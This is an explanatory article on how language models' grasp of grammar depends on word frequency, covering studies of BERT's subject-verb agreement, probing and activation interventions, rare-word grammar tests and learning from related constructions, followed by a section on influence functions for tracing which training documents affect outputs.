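A word-pair learner records only which words tend to occur together, for example that "dogs run" is more common than "dogs runs". It doesn't represent singular or plural, so it should do well on familiar pairs and badly on pairs absent from its training data.

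A noisy rule-follower has the right rule but sometimes misclassifies a word, perhaps treating "confront" as a singular verb because it rarely appeared in the training data. It should handle new subject-verb pairs about as well as familiar ones but make more mistakes with rare words. Its mistakes should come from misclassifying the subject or the verb as singular or plural.

### Testing BERT on sense and nonsense

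Google trained the original BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books that is no longer public. Wei and colleagues trained their own version on Wikipedia alone, which has 2.3 billion tokens, so they could count every word. BERT can only score a word for a gap if the word is a single token, so they made sure that both forms of each test verb were in the vocabulary. Because "announces" is a single token, the model has no access to the -s at the end and has to learn from context that the word is singular.

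In each test, the researchers hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to its singular or plural form. One test set contained 23,298 natural sentences from Wikipedia. These show how well BERT does on ordinary text, but many contain other clues to the verb's number, such as the word "two" or another verb with the same subject. BERT may also have been trained on some of them.

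The researchers therefore built a second set of nonce sentences, which are grammatical but make no sense. They examined 600 Wikipedia sentences and kept 56 as templates. They rejected the others mostly because something besides the subject showed whether the verb should be singular or plural. They filled the templates with different subjects and verbs. "The investigation of chaperones has a long history", for instance, could become "The cities of chaperones play a long history". With 200 nouns and 336 verbs, each in the singular and the plural, this gave about 7.5 million sentences. One of the researchers took the test on 154 of them and got one wrong.

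BERT chose the wrong form in 3.2% of the natural sentences and 16.8% of the nonce sentences. The table splits these errors by whether the subject and verb had ever appeared in the same training sentence, and compares BERT with two strategies that use only counts.

| Error rate (%) | Natural, pair seen | Natural, pair unseen | Nonce, pair seen | Nonce, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
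| Choose the form seen more often with the subject | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A model that learned only word pairs would guess on unseen pairs and get half of them wrong. BERT did far better, so it must have learned something about each word that it can apply to new combinations. But it is not an ideal rule-follower, since its error rate on natural sentences more than doubled when the pair was new. Part of that increase may come from the rarity of the words themselves, because two rare words are less likely to have appeared together.

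### Common verbs and common rivals

BERT made fewer errors on verb forms that were more common in Wikipedia. Its errors also depended on how common the incorrect form of the verb was.

In *The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition*, Ambridge, Kidd and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that common forms prevent children's errors when those forms are correct and cause errors when a less common form is correct. Wei and colleagues based their two predictions for BERT on this work. One concerns absolute frequency, how often the correct form appears in the corpus, and the other concerns relative frequency, how often it appears compared with the competing form.

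On nonce sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one. When the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. For example, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats". BERT was wrong 0.2% of the time when the correct form was "combat" and 79.6% of the time when it was "combats".

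These figures may exaggerate the effect on grammar, because "combat" is usually a noun. The test compares the probabilities of two words without checking their part of speech, so any probability BERT gives to "combat" as a noun counts towards the plural verb. The most extreme case was "longs", which BERT got wrong 98.5% of the time. The plural form, "long", is nearly always an adjective.

Absolute and relative frequency also tend to rise together, since a very common form is usually more common than the alternative form. We therefore cannot tell from the counts alone which of them matters, or whether both do.

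### Changing how often BERT sees a verb

To separate the two, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs whose singular and plural forms each appear at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia. The list includes "announce", "confront" and "portray", and almost all the words on it are used only as verbs, which largely avoids the problem with "combat". They removed every sentence containing any of these verbs, then put back as many as each experiment required.

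In the experiment on absolute frequency, the two forms of each verb were equally common. The researchers trained nine BERT models on 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 occurrences of each form. The table gives the error rates on nonce sentences for six of the models.

| Training examples of each form | Error, pair seen (%) | Error, pair unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
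| 30 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

After one example of each form, BERT performed no better than chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 examples, and going from 100 to 10,000 lowered the error rate by less than 10 percentage points. The training corpora differed in size by less than 1%, and the models trained on the most and fewest examples were almost equally accurate at predicting hidden words overall (59.96% and 59.91%), so the number of examples of the 60 verbs caused the difference in error rate.

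The table also helps explain the earlier result on unseen pairs. Among verbs with the same frequency, it made little difference whether the model had seen the verb with that particular subject. Because this comparison holds verb frequency fixed, it is stronger evidence than the overall error rates that the model isn't just learning word pairs. The 63.4% in the first row looks like an exception, but it comes from only 672 sentences, compared with 1.3 million for the unseen pairs.

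Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT needs some 10 to 100 examples of a verb before it learns whether the verb is singular or plural. In *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models* (2021), a shorter account of the work, Wei and Garrette say it needs about 100 to use the verb reliably. In principle, one example could be enough, since anyone who reads "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is a plural verb.

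BERT may learn more slowly because it cannot use a word's spelling and because many examples of a bare form give no information about number, since "announce" is also the infinitive in "to announce". BERT goes through its corpus many times, so 100 examples means 100 different sentences, each of which it processes repeatedly. The researchers suggest testing whether larger models, or models that can use the parts of a word, need fewer examples.

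In the experiment on relative frequency, the researchers fixed the number of examples of one form of each verb at either 100 or 1,000 and varied the number for the other form from 1 to 10,000. BERT's training data might contain "confronts" 100 times and "confront" 10,000 times. The researchers varied the singular form for 30 of the verbs and the plural form for the other 30, so a general preference for singular or plural verbs could not produce the result.

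As the competing form became more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose frequency was held fixed, even though that form appeared in training as often as before. BERT also made fewer errors when the competing form was the correct answer. Absolute and relative frequency therefore both affect how well BERT follows the rule.

### Reading number from BERT's activations

If BERT is a noisy rule-follower, its agreement errors should come from misclassifying singular words as plural, or plural words as singular. Wei and colleagues tested this with two probes, small classifiers that they trained to predict from BERT's internal activations whether a word is singular or plural.

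For the subject probe, the researchers hid the verb in a nonce sentence and recorded BERT's activations at the gap. Only the subject indicates whether the missing verb should be singular or plural, so if the probe can predict this from the activations, BERT must have identified the subject and its number. The researchers trained the probe on some of the nouns and templates and tested it on others.

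For the verb probe, they hid the subject and kept the verb, so that only the verb could indicate singular or plural. They trained this probe on other verbs and tested it on the 60 whose frequency they had changed.

In the experiment on absolute frequency, the verb probe made fewer errors as the verbs became more common, just as BERT did. The subject probe's error rate stayed the same, as expected, since only the verbs changed. The two probes' combined errors came close to BERT's errors on the agreement test, as expected if BERT is a noisy rule-follower. If BERT has not learned that "confront" is plural, it may put the word after "the teacher" even though it applies the rule correctly.

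The two error rates should not add up, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a model misjudges the subject 10% of the time and the verb 20% of the time, independently. It chooses the wrong form only when it makes exactly one of these mistakes, which happens 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of the time. Wei and colleagues also compared overall rates at each frequency, but showing that BERT fails on the same verbs as the probe would be more convincing.

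Rare nouns should cause errors in the same way, but BERT was no better with common nouns than with rare ones. This agrees with *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2020). The result may not be evidence against the noisy rule-follower, because every noun in Wei and colleagues' test appears at least 100 times in the corpus. For verbs, 100 occurrences were enough for BERT to learn most of what it would learn about whether a verb is singular or plural.

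In the experiment on relative frequency, by contrast, making the verb's other form more common increased BERT's agreement errors without affecting the verb probe's accuracy. The probe identified "confronts" as singular about as accurately when "confront" was much more common, yet BERT was more likely to choose "confront" after a singular subject. Misjudging the verb's number therefore can't explain these errors. Wei and colleagues still think the noisy rule-follower describes BERT best, but they acknowledge that it does not account for this preference for the more common form, which is closer to what a word-pair learner would do.

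### What a successful probe leaves open

The explanation of both results depends on probes, which can find information that the model does not use. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately, after training the model. A probe's success shows that a property correlates with the model's activations, but not that the property affects the model's predictions.

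A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use at that point. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a probe on BERT to predict whether a word began a phrase. It was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. When they erased this information from BERT's final activations, BERT's accuracy at identifying words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT was therefore not using the phrase boundaries in its final layer, though it may have used them in an earlier one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on nested brackets. Probes could detect how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing that information had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

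A probe may also learn the answers from its own training data. Belinkov describes earlier experiments in which probes learned labels that researchers had randomly assigned to words. Probes that can learn complicated patterns, like those Wei and colleagues used, were more prone to this than simple linear ones. But Wei and colleagues tested their probes on words the probes had not been trained on, so memorising words would not have helped.

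A less obvious weakness of the verb probe is that it reads activations from a sentence in which the verb is visible, whereas the agreement test hides the verb. In that test, BERT chooses between "confront" and "confronts" by comparing the activations at the gap with a stored embedding for each word. The probe therefore shows that BERT can represent "confronts" as singular when it reads the word, but not necessarily that this information is available when it chooses the word. Wei and colleagues claim only that BERT's predictions could in principle depend on this information.

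A failure by the verb probe is also ambiguous, because the researchers trained it on verbs that had kept their normal frequencies. If BERT represents the number of a very rare verb in some other way, the probe would miss it.

### Changing the activations

We get better evidence of what information a model uses by changing its activations and seeing whether its answers change. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased information about number from BERT and found that this made it worse at subject-verb agreement. The erasure did harm at the subject's position in the first eight layers and at the verb's position in the last few. BERT evidently passes the subject's number to the verb's position, mostly through other words in the sentence.

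They also found that BERT represents number differently in nouns and verbs. Removing the verb representation of number from a noun, or the noun representation from a verb, had little effect. From the sixth layer on, however, BERT represents number in much the same way in hidden and visible verbs, which makes Wei and colleagues' decision to test visible verbs more reasonable.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number instead of erasing it. BERT's activations for each token are a list of 768 values, h. Using a series of linear probes, they found up to eight directions b₁, …, bₖ in which singular and plural subjects differ. They then changed the activations to

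h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ),

where λⱼ is how far h extends in direction bⱼ. With α = 1, this removes the information about number. With α = 2, it turns each λⱼ into −λⱼ, so that a singular subject should look plural to the rest of the network.

The strongest version of the change, with α = 5, reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" from 91.7% to 15.4%. It did not make BERT worse at predicting words that are neither singular nor plural, so the drop was not a result of general damage to the model.

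Researchers have found similar mechanisms in models that predict the next token. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced most of the agreement in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, made a much smaller Pythia model produce singular verbs by removing features that mark a subject as plural. Removing the singular features was less effective, which suggests that the model treats singular as the default. Such a model might mistake a rare plural noun for a singular one because it has not learned to mark that noun as plural.

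These experiments support the idea that BERT uses a general representation of number, not just memorized word pairs. But they don't show that it uses this representation for rare verbs. Hao and Linzen tested only "is" and "are", which are among the most common words in English, and Yao and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that were single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

### Is the rule overridden or absent?

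Wei and colleagues do not establish why BERT predicts a common verb form that breaks the rule. BERT may represent the rule but give more weight to frequency, or it may have no rule for such verbs.

The last step of BERT's calculation shows how frequency could override a rule. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied this step, in which the model turns its activations into a probability for each word. For two verb forms v and v′, their description of BERT implies

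log p(v)/p(v′) = z · (w_v − w_v′) + b · (w_v − w_v′) + c_v − c_v′.

Here z stands for the activations at the gap, w_v is the embedding of v, and b and c are biases, fixed numbers that BERT learns in training. Only the first term depends on the sentence, so the subject can affect the result only through that term. The other terms favour the same form in every sentence.

Suppose "combats" is correct and the subject contributes 3 in its favour. On its own, that would make "combats" about 20 times as probable as "combat". If the biases contribute −4.6, a ratio of 1 to 100, the total is −1.6. BERT would then give "combat" about five times the probability of "combats", even though the subject favoured the correct form.

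Kobayashi and colleagues found that these biases favour common words. When they removed b from BERT, its predictions became more evenly spread over common and rare words. They did not test agreement, so the biases are only a possible explanation of Wei and colleagues' result.

The error rates on nonce sentences also suggest that BERT uses the subject when choosing a verb form. For verbs with one form at least 16 times as common as the other, BERT chose the common form 97.8% of the time when it was correct and 62.5% of the time when it was not. For verbs with the most uneven frequencies, the subject made almost no difference to the choice, since BERT nearly always chose "long" over "longs". But the subject may still have affected the probabilities of the two forms. If a singular subject makes "longs" more probable, but not more probable than "long", then frequency is overriding agreement.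 If the subject has no effect on the two probabilities, BERT probably has no rule for that verb.

Models favour common forms before they learn agreement. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights throughout training. At first, the models favoured whichever verb form was more common in the training data, whatever the subject was. They gave "is" a higher probability than "are", but with other verbs they favoured the plural, such as "admire" over "admires". They then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, which led to more errors in phrases like "the athletes near the bike know", and only later improved on all kinds of sentence. Chan and colleagues' models went through a similar sequence as they learned to compare countries.

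According to Wei and Garrette, BERT has this preference because it has learned that subjects and verbs agree and that some words are more common than others, but has not learned that agreement is a requirement while frequency is only a tendency.

Young children make similar mistakes. Räsänen, Ambridge and Pine (2013), in *Infinitives or bare stems?*, asked 22 English-speaking three- and four-year-olds to produce sentences with 48 verbs. The more a verb's bare form outnumbered its -s form in a sample of the speech children hear, the more often the children left off the -s, saying "he play" instead of "he plays". Ambridge and colleagues argue that any theory of how children learn language must explain such effects, even if it holds that children are born with abstract grammatical categories. So, as with multiplication, a learner that does worse on less common items may still have a rule.

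## Has the grammar finding held for newer models and other constructions?

Newer models still judge grammar less accurately when the words are rare, but on average the difference is only one or two percentage points. It is much larger for constructions that depend on knowing a particular word, such as the passive, which some verbs don't allow. Models can also learn a construction from related ones without seeing a single example of it.

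### Why nouns and verbs gave different results

Yu and colleagues found that noun frequency makes almost no difference to how well models handle agreement, a year before Wei and colleagues showed that verb frequency affects it in BERT. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and another next-token model, Transformer-XL, on six kinds of sentence with subject-verb agreement and four with reflexive pronouns such as "themselves". Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance between nouns, although the most common nouns appeared more than ten thousand times as often as the rarest.

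The two results are compatible, because the studies varied different words and measured different things. Yu and colleagues put each noun into 500 sentences of each kind, with the other words chosen at random, and averaged the model's preference for the correct form. For BERT and the sentence "The horse walks", that preference is

½ [log p(walks | horse) − log p(walk | horse) + log p(walk | horses) − log p(walks | horses)].

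The score can't detect a bias towards the more common verb form, which caused many of the errors in Wei and colleagues' test. If BERT favours "walk" over "walks" whatever the subject, that preference lowers the first difference and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels out.

Nouns may also need very few examples. Yu and colleagues added an invented noun, "wug", to BERT and GPT-2. After training on five sentences of the form "The wug is" plus an adjective, both models handled "wug" about as well as real nouns. Five sentences like "The wug walks" helped less.

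Some common nouns scored low, even though models should have learned all of them well if five sentences are enough. Nouns that scored high in one model tended to score high in the others, so the cause probably lies in the training text. Yu and colleagues did not identify the cause.

### A grammar test with rarer words

BLiMP is a widely used English grammar test made of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Most of the words in BLiMP are common, so White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 types of pair with nouns, verbs and adjectives of controlled frequency. These words appear roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of ordinary text in the common version, and roughly 16 to 160 times per billion in the rarest.

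The researchers tested seven base models (models without later training as assistants) from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families. The rare words made sentences much less probable, but average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 76.0%. The drop ranged from 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 2.6 points for Gemma 4 31B, and it was not consistently smaller for larger models.

Familiar word combinations can't explain this stability. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never appeared in the corpus rose from 18% in the common version to 86% in the rarest, but accuracy changed little. A model that had learned only which words go together would have done far worse.

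The results differ greatly between constructions, which the average doesn't show. The table gives mean results for six of the base models, scored in two ways. One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The other compares the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether each sentence is acceptable.

| Construction | Sentence probability: common words (%) | Change with rarest words (points) | Yes/No question: common words (%) | Change with rarest words (points) |
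|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive in an embedded clause | 65.3 | −9.9 | 90.5 | −17.9 |
| Passive | 79.9 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −15.1 |
| Leaving out the object | 66.6 | −1.6 | 87.0 | −14.4 |
| Causative verbs | 73.3 | −0.1 | 93.1 | −9.2 |
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | 97.4 | −7.5 | 97.9 | −8.5 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 65.5 | +9.1 | 82.3 | +5.0 |

Accuracy fell most where the answer depends on a fact about one word. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "lolled" is not, because "loll" takes no object, which its spelling doesn't show. Similarly, "herself" is correct in "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" because a bhikkhuni is a woman.

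Agreement held up and sometimes improved. White and Arase suggest that common words bring misleading associations, and that with rare words the model relies more on visible endings. Tokenization may also contribute. Newer models usually split rare words into pieces, so they may process the ending separately, which BERT could not do with the verbs in Wei and colleagues' study.

Some of the decline comes from the test itself. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. For the constructions on which models declined, the speakers could not decide on 32.5% of the rarest pairs, compared with 15.6% of the common ones. When they decided, they chose the intended sentence 87.7% of the time for the rarest pairs and 97.7% for the common ones. The models' Yes/No accuracy fell by 6.7 points on these pairs, and it still fell by 4.2 points on those for which at least two of the three speakers chose the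 intended sentence.

The frequencies are also general estimates for English, not counts from each model's pretraining corpus. A word that occurs 16 times per billion words would appear about 16,000 times in a trillion, far more than the 100 or so examples that BERT needed to learn a verb's number. So the test may contain few words that are rare for a large model. It also doesn't vary how common one form of a verb is relative to the other, which had the largest effect on BERT.

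### Adding a memory of examples

If a model handles rare words badly because its weights hold too little about them, access to stored examples might help. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested this with a method that adds a searchable store of training text to a finished model. Each entry pairs the model's internal activations for a passage with the token that came next. At test time, the method finds the k entries whose activations are closest to the current ones and mixes their next tokens into the prediction:

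p = 0.25 p_stored + 0.75 p_model.

They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and a 124-million-weight model trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear. They used k = 16 for the main results. The table compares accuracy on minimal pairs that contain rare words with accuracy on pairs that contain common words.

| Test | Model | Rare words, no store (%) | Rare words, with store (%) | Common minus rare, no store (points) | Common minus rare, with store (points) |
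|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Small | 60 | 76 | 31 | 14 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 XL | 71 | 83 | 25 | 12 |
| Wh-questions | Small | 61 | 70 | 31 | 18 |
| Wh-questions | GPT-2 XL | 69 | 74 | 24 | 19 |
| Relative clauses | Small | 48 | 65 | 40 | 24 |
| Relative clauses | GPT-2 XL | 41 | 70 | 48 | 25 |

The store narrowed the difference in every case but never closed it. For wh-questions in the small model, the difference narrowed partly because accuracy on common words fell from 92% to 88%.

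Examples with the same sentence structure helped most. For rare words, random examples with a matching structure worked at least as well as examples that were close in activations but had a different structure. Searching for examples by word meaning alone mostly gave no benefit or lowered accuracy. This suggests that part of the difficulty is applying a known pattern to an unfamiliar word, although Liu and Kim point out that their methods don't cleanly separate structure from meaning.

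These differences are far larger than those in FreqBLiMP, perhaps partly because the models are older and smaller. Liu and Kim also sorted existing test sentences by word frequency instead of rebuilding the same types of sentence with rarer words, so their rare-word sentences may be harder in other ways.

### Learning a construction without examples

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", even though "a" normally doesn't go with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model needs examples of this construction to learn it. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its sentences, and trained new models with and without them.

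A model got a test item right if it preferred "a beautiful five days" to all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Random guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and those that had seen no examples of the construction still scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald also replaced the examples with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that corpus scored only 37% on the ungrammatical order, which is lower than the 47% that other models scored on the real construction without having seen it.

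Something else in English must therefore support the construction. To find it, the researchers also removed other phrases. Removing phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", made the unseen construction much less probable. The effect was smaller when they instead removed as much unrelated text as in their largest deletion. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though these look more like the construction.

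Direct examples still helped, and their variety mattered as well as their number. The researchers split the 2,448 examples into halves, one with more varied words in the construction and one with more repetition. Models generally learned the construction better from the more varied half.

### Learning what not to say

A learner also has to avoid ungrammatical sentences that a pattern seems to allow. "The water boiled" can become "Dad boiled the water", but "The baby laughed" can't become "Mom laughed the baby". Children sometimes make this mistake and later stop, although adults rarely correct them.

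Linguists have proposed two frequency-based explanations for how learners come to reject sentences like "Mom laughed the baby". Under entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "he laughed", makes the learner less willing to use the verb in a new pattern. Under preemption, the evidence comes from a competing phrase with the same meaning. A child who keeps hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" instead of the shorter "Mom laughed the baby" concludes that people don't say the shorter version. The two are hard to separate in human learners because every use that counts for preemption also counts for entrenchment.

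Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reported evidence for preemption in 14 existing models. Their examples included "donate", which allows "She donated the books to the library" but not "She donated the library the books". They measured how much less probable the wrong sentence was than the right one. This difference depended mainly on how often the verb appeared in the competing pattern, and much less on its total frequency. When they trained GPT-2 further with three times as many sentences of the correct type, the difference grew by 0.73 bits per word.

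*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) objects that this measure can indicate preemption where there is none. For example, the wrong sentence might have a surprisal (−log₂ of its probability) of 12 bits and the right one 10. If further training lowers the right one's surprisal to 9, the difference grows from 2 to 3 bits, even though the wrong sentence is exactly as probable as before. The further training also started from a model that had already learned to avoid these errors, so it can't show how the model learned to avoid them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

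Wang and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They chose six verbs: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they made one corpus without any of the competing phrases, such as "made her laugh", and another without the same number of other uses, such as "he laughed", so the verb was equally frequent in both. They measured only the probability of ungrammatical sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary".

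For most of the verbs, removing "made her laugh" lowered the probability of the error, whereas preemption predicts an increase. Entrenchment doesn't predict the decrease either, because it counts all uses of the verb equally and so predicts no difference between the two corpora.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat the competing phrase as evidence for the error. Verbs like "boil" allow both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so a model may learn that a verb found in one pattern can also appear in the other. Learning from related constructions, which helped with "a beautiful five days", would cause a mistake here. In line with this, the probabilities of the two patterns tended to rise and fall together when a model trained on text containing the competing phrase.

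Removing the competing phrases for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, had a different result. It made the errors somewhat more probable than removing the same number of other uses did, which is weak evidence for preemption across verbs. The evidence on single verbs is limited because the corpus has only 99 competing phrases with "laugh" and 15 with "smile". Results might differ with larger models or corpora.

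When Wang and colleagues applied Guo and colleagues' measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption. The disagreement therefore comes at least partly from the use of different measures.

### Child-directed speech and Wikipedia

The rest of the corpus may affect how much a model depends on the frequency of individual words. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained small models in English, French and German on either speech to children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. Earlier work had suggested that speech to children is especially good training material for grammar.

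To allow a fair comparison, the paper's new agreement tests use nouns and verbs that appear in both corpora, with a balanced range of frequencies. Next-token models trained on Wikipedia did better than those trained on child-directed speech in all three languages. In English, the Wikipedia models scored 72% to 75%, compared with 63% for the others.

The researchers then used the frequencies of the subject and verb to predict how strongly each model preferred the correct sentence. Frequency explained more of the variation in models trained on child-directed speech, possibly because this speech is repetitive. It has about a fifth as many different words as the same amount of English Wikipedia text, so a model can get further by memorising. However, the link between relying less on frequency and scoring higher was weak (correlation −0.34, p = 0.10), and the tests used at most ten nouns and ten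 verbs per language.

### Changing the function words

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", are among the most common words in any text, and they also mark its structure. "The", for instance, marks the start of a noun phrase. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) separated the words' frequency from their structural role by altering English Wikipedia in several ways and training a GPT-2-sized model on each version. They changed the BLiMP test sentences to match and left out pairs that depended on the function words themselves.

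| Change to the function words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7 |
| Only five different words, one for each category | 70.9 |
| Ten invented variants of each word | 69.7 |
| Moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7 |
| Chosen according to the next word | 67.4 |
| Shuffled at random | 67.0 |
| Removed | 60.7 |

Replacing each function word with ten variants made each one much rarer but left its grammatical role intact, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. Shuffling the function words kept the same words and the same positions for them but broke their connection with the surrounding phrase, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Accuracy also fell with only five very frequent function words, but that drop was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that function words need to be frequent enough to be reliable and varied enough to distinguish different kinds of phrases.

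## Which training documents influence a model when it reasons?

When two language models from Cohere solved simple maths problems, the most influential training documents often showed how to solve such problems but seldom contained the answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents contained the answer much more often. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using influence scores, which estimate how much a single document affects the probability of an output.

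How far to trust the result depends on how good the approximations behind those scores are.

### From one document to one answer

Influence scores come from influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates how retraining a model without a given document would change it.

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on document z, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training on N documents looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε. The best weights become

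θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes the document. At a minimum the gradient, which lists the slope with respect to each weight, is zero:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The first-order change in the weights is therefore

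dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The negative gradient is the direction that most quickly improves the model's prediction of the document. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, a small move makes the model much worse on the other documents, so one document can't shift the weights far. Multiplying the negative gradient by H⁻¹ accounts for this.

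The last step goes from the weights to an answer. If f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer given the question, the chain rule gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is positive if the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. Multiplying it by ε gives the predicted change in the answer's log-probability.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the prediction is. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 5, and H is 1. The gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so its influence on the mean is 4. Removing it means setting ε to −1/3, which gives a predicted mean of 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. The true mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

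The predicted shift is too small because the exact solution, θ*(ε) = (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0. With more data, removing one number is a smaller step along the curve, so the error shrinks. For the mean of a thousand numbers, the predicted shift is only 0.1% too small.

Estimating the effect on an output adds another error. Suppose this model gives a number x a log-probability of −½(x − θ)² plus a constant. For x = 6 the gradient of f is 1, so the estimated drop in the log-probability of 6 from removing the 9 is 1.33. The actual drop is 4, from −0.5 to −4.5 (leaving out the constant).

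### Influence functions for large models

Neural networks don't meet the conditions of this derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. Earlier researchers had found that influence function estimates for neural networks often didn't match the results of retraining.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a more modest definition of influence. It starts from the finished model and gives one document more weight, with a penalty for moving away from the existing parameters and predictions. The formula replaces the Hessian, H, with a better-behaved approximation, G + λI. The score then describes a small adjustment to a trained model rather than a second training run. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss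 larger effects, such as a document's part in forming a complex mechanism inside the network.

The other obstacle is the matrix's size. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 7 billion rows and columns, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues adapted an existing approximation, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of the matrix for each layer. It then builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC gets a set of directions from these smaller matrices and uses a sample of gradients to estimate how sharply the loss curves along each direction.

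A block in this form is easy to invert and much smaller. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries, but EK-FAC stores only about 3 million numbers. In a model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC's estimates matched the modest definition about as well as those of a much slower standard method, and better than a simple comparison of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the definition itself reflects full training.

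They applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One model output they examined was the solution to a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, a typical influential passage was a legal text about the clips that secure a lift. For the largest, the most influential passage solved a trigonometry problem, and the next worked out the average number of friends in a group of girls. Larger models thus seem to draw on passages with related reasoning, while smaller ones draw on passages with the same words.

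No single passage mattered very much. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, and no passage scored that high for any of the eight outputs the researchers plotted. They conclude that the models learned these answers from many passages together. A passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

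### A hundred questions and five million documents

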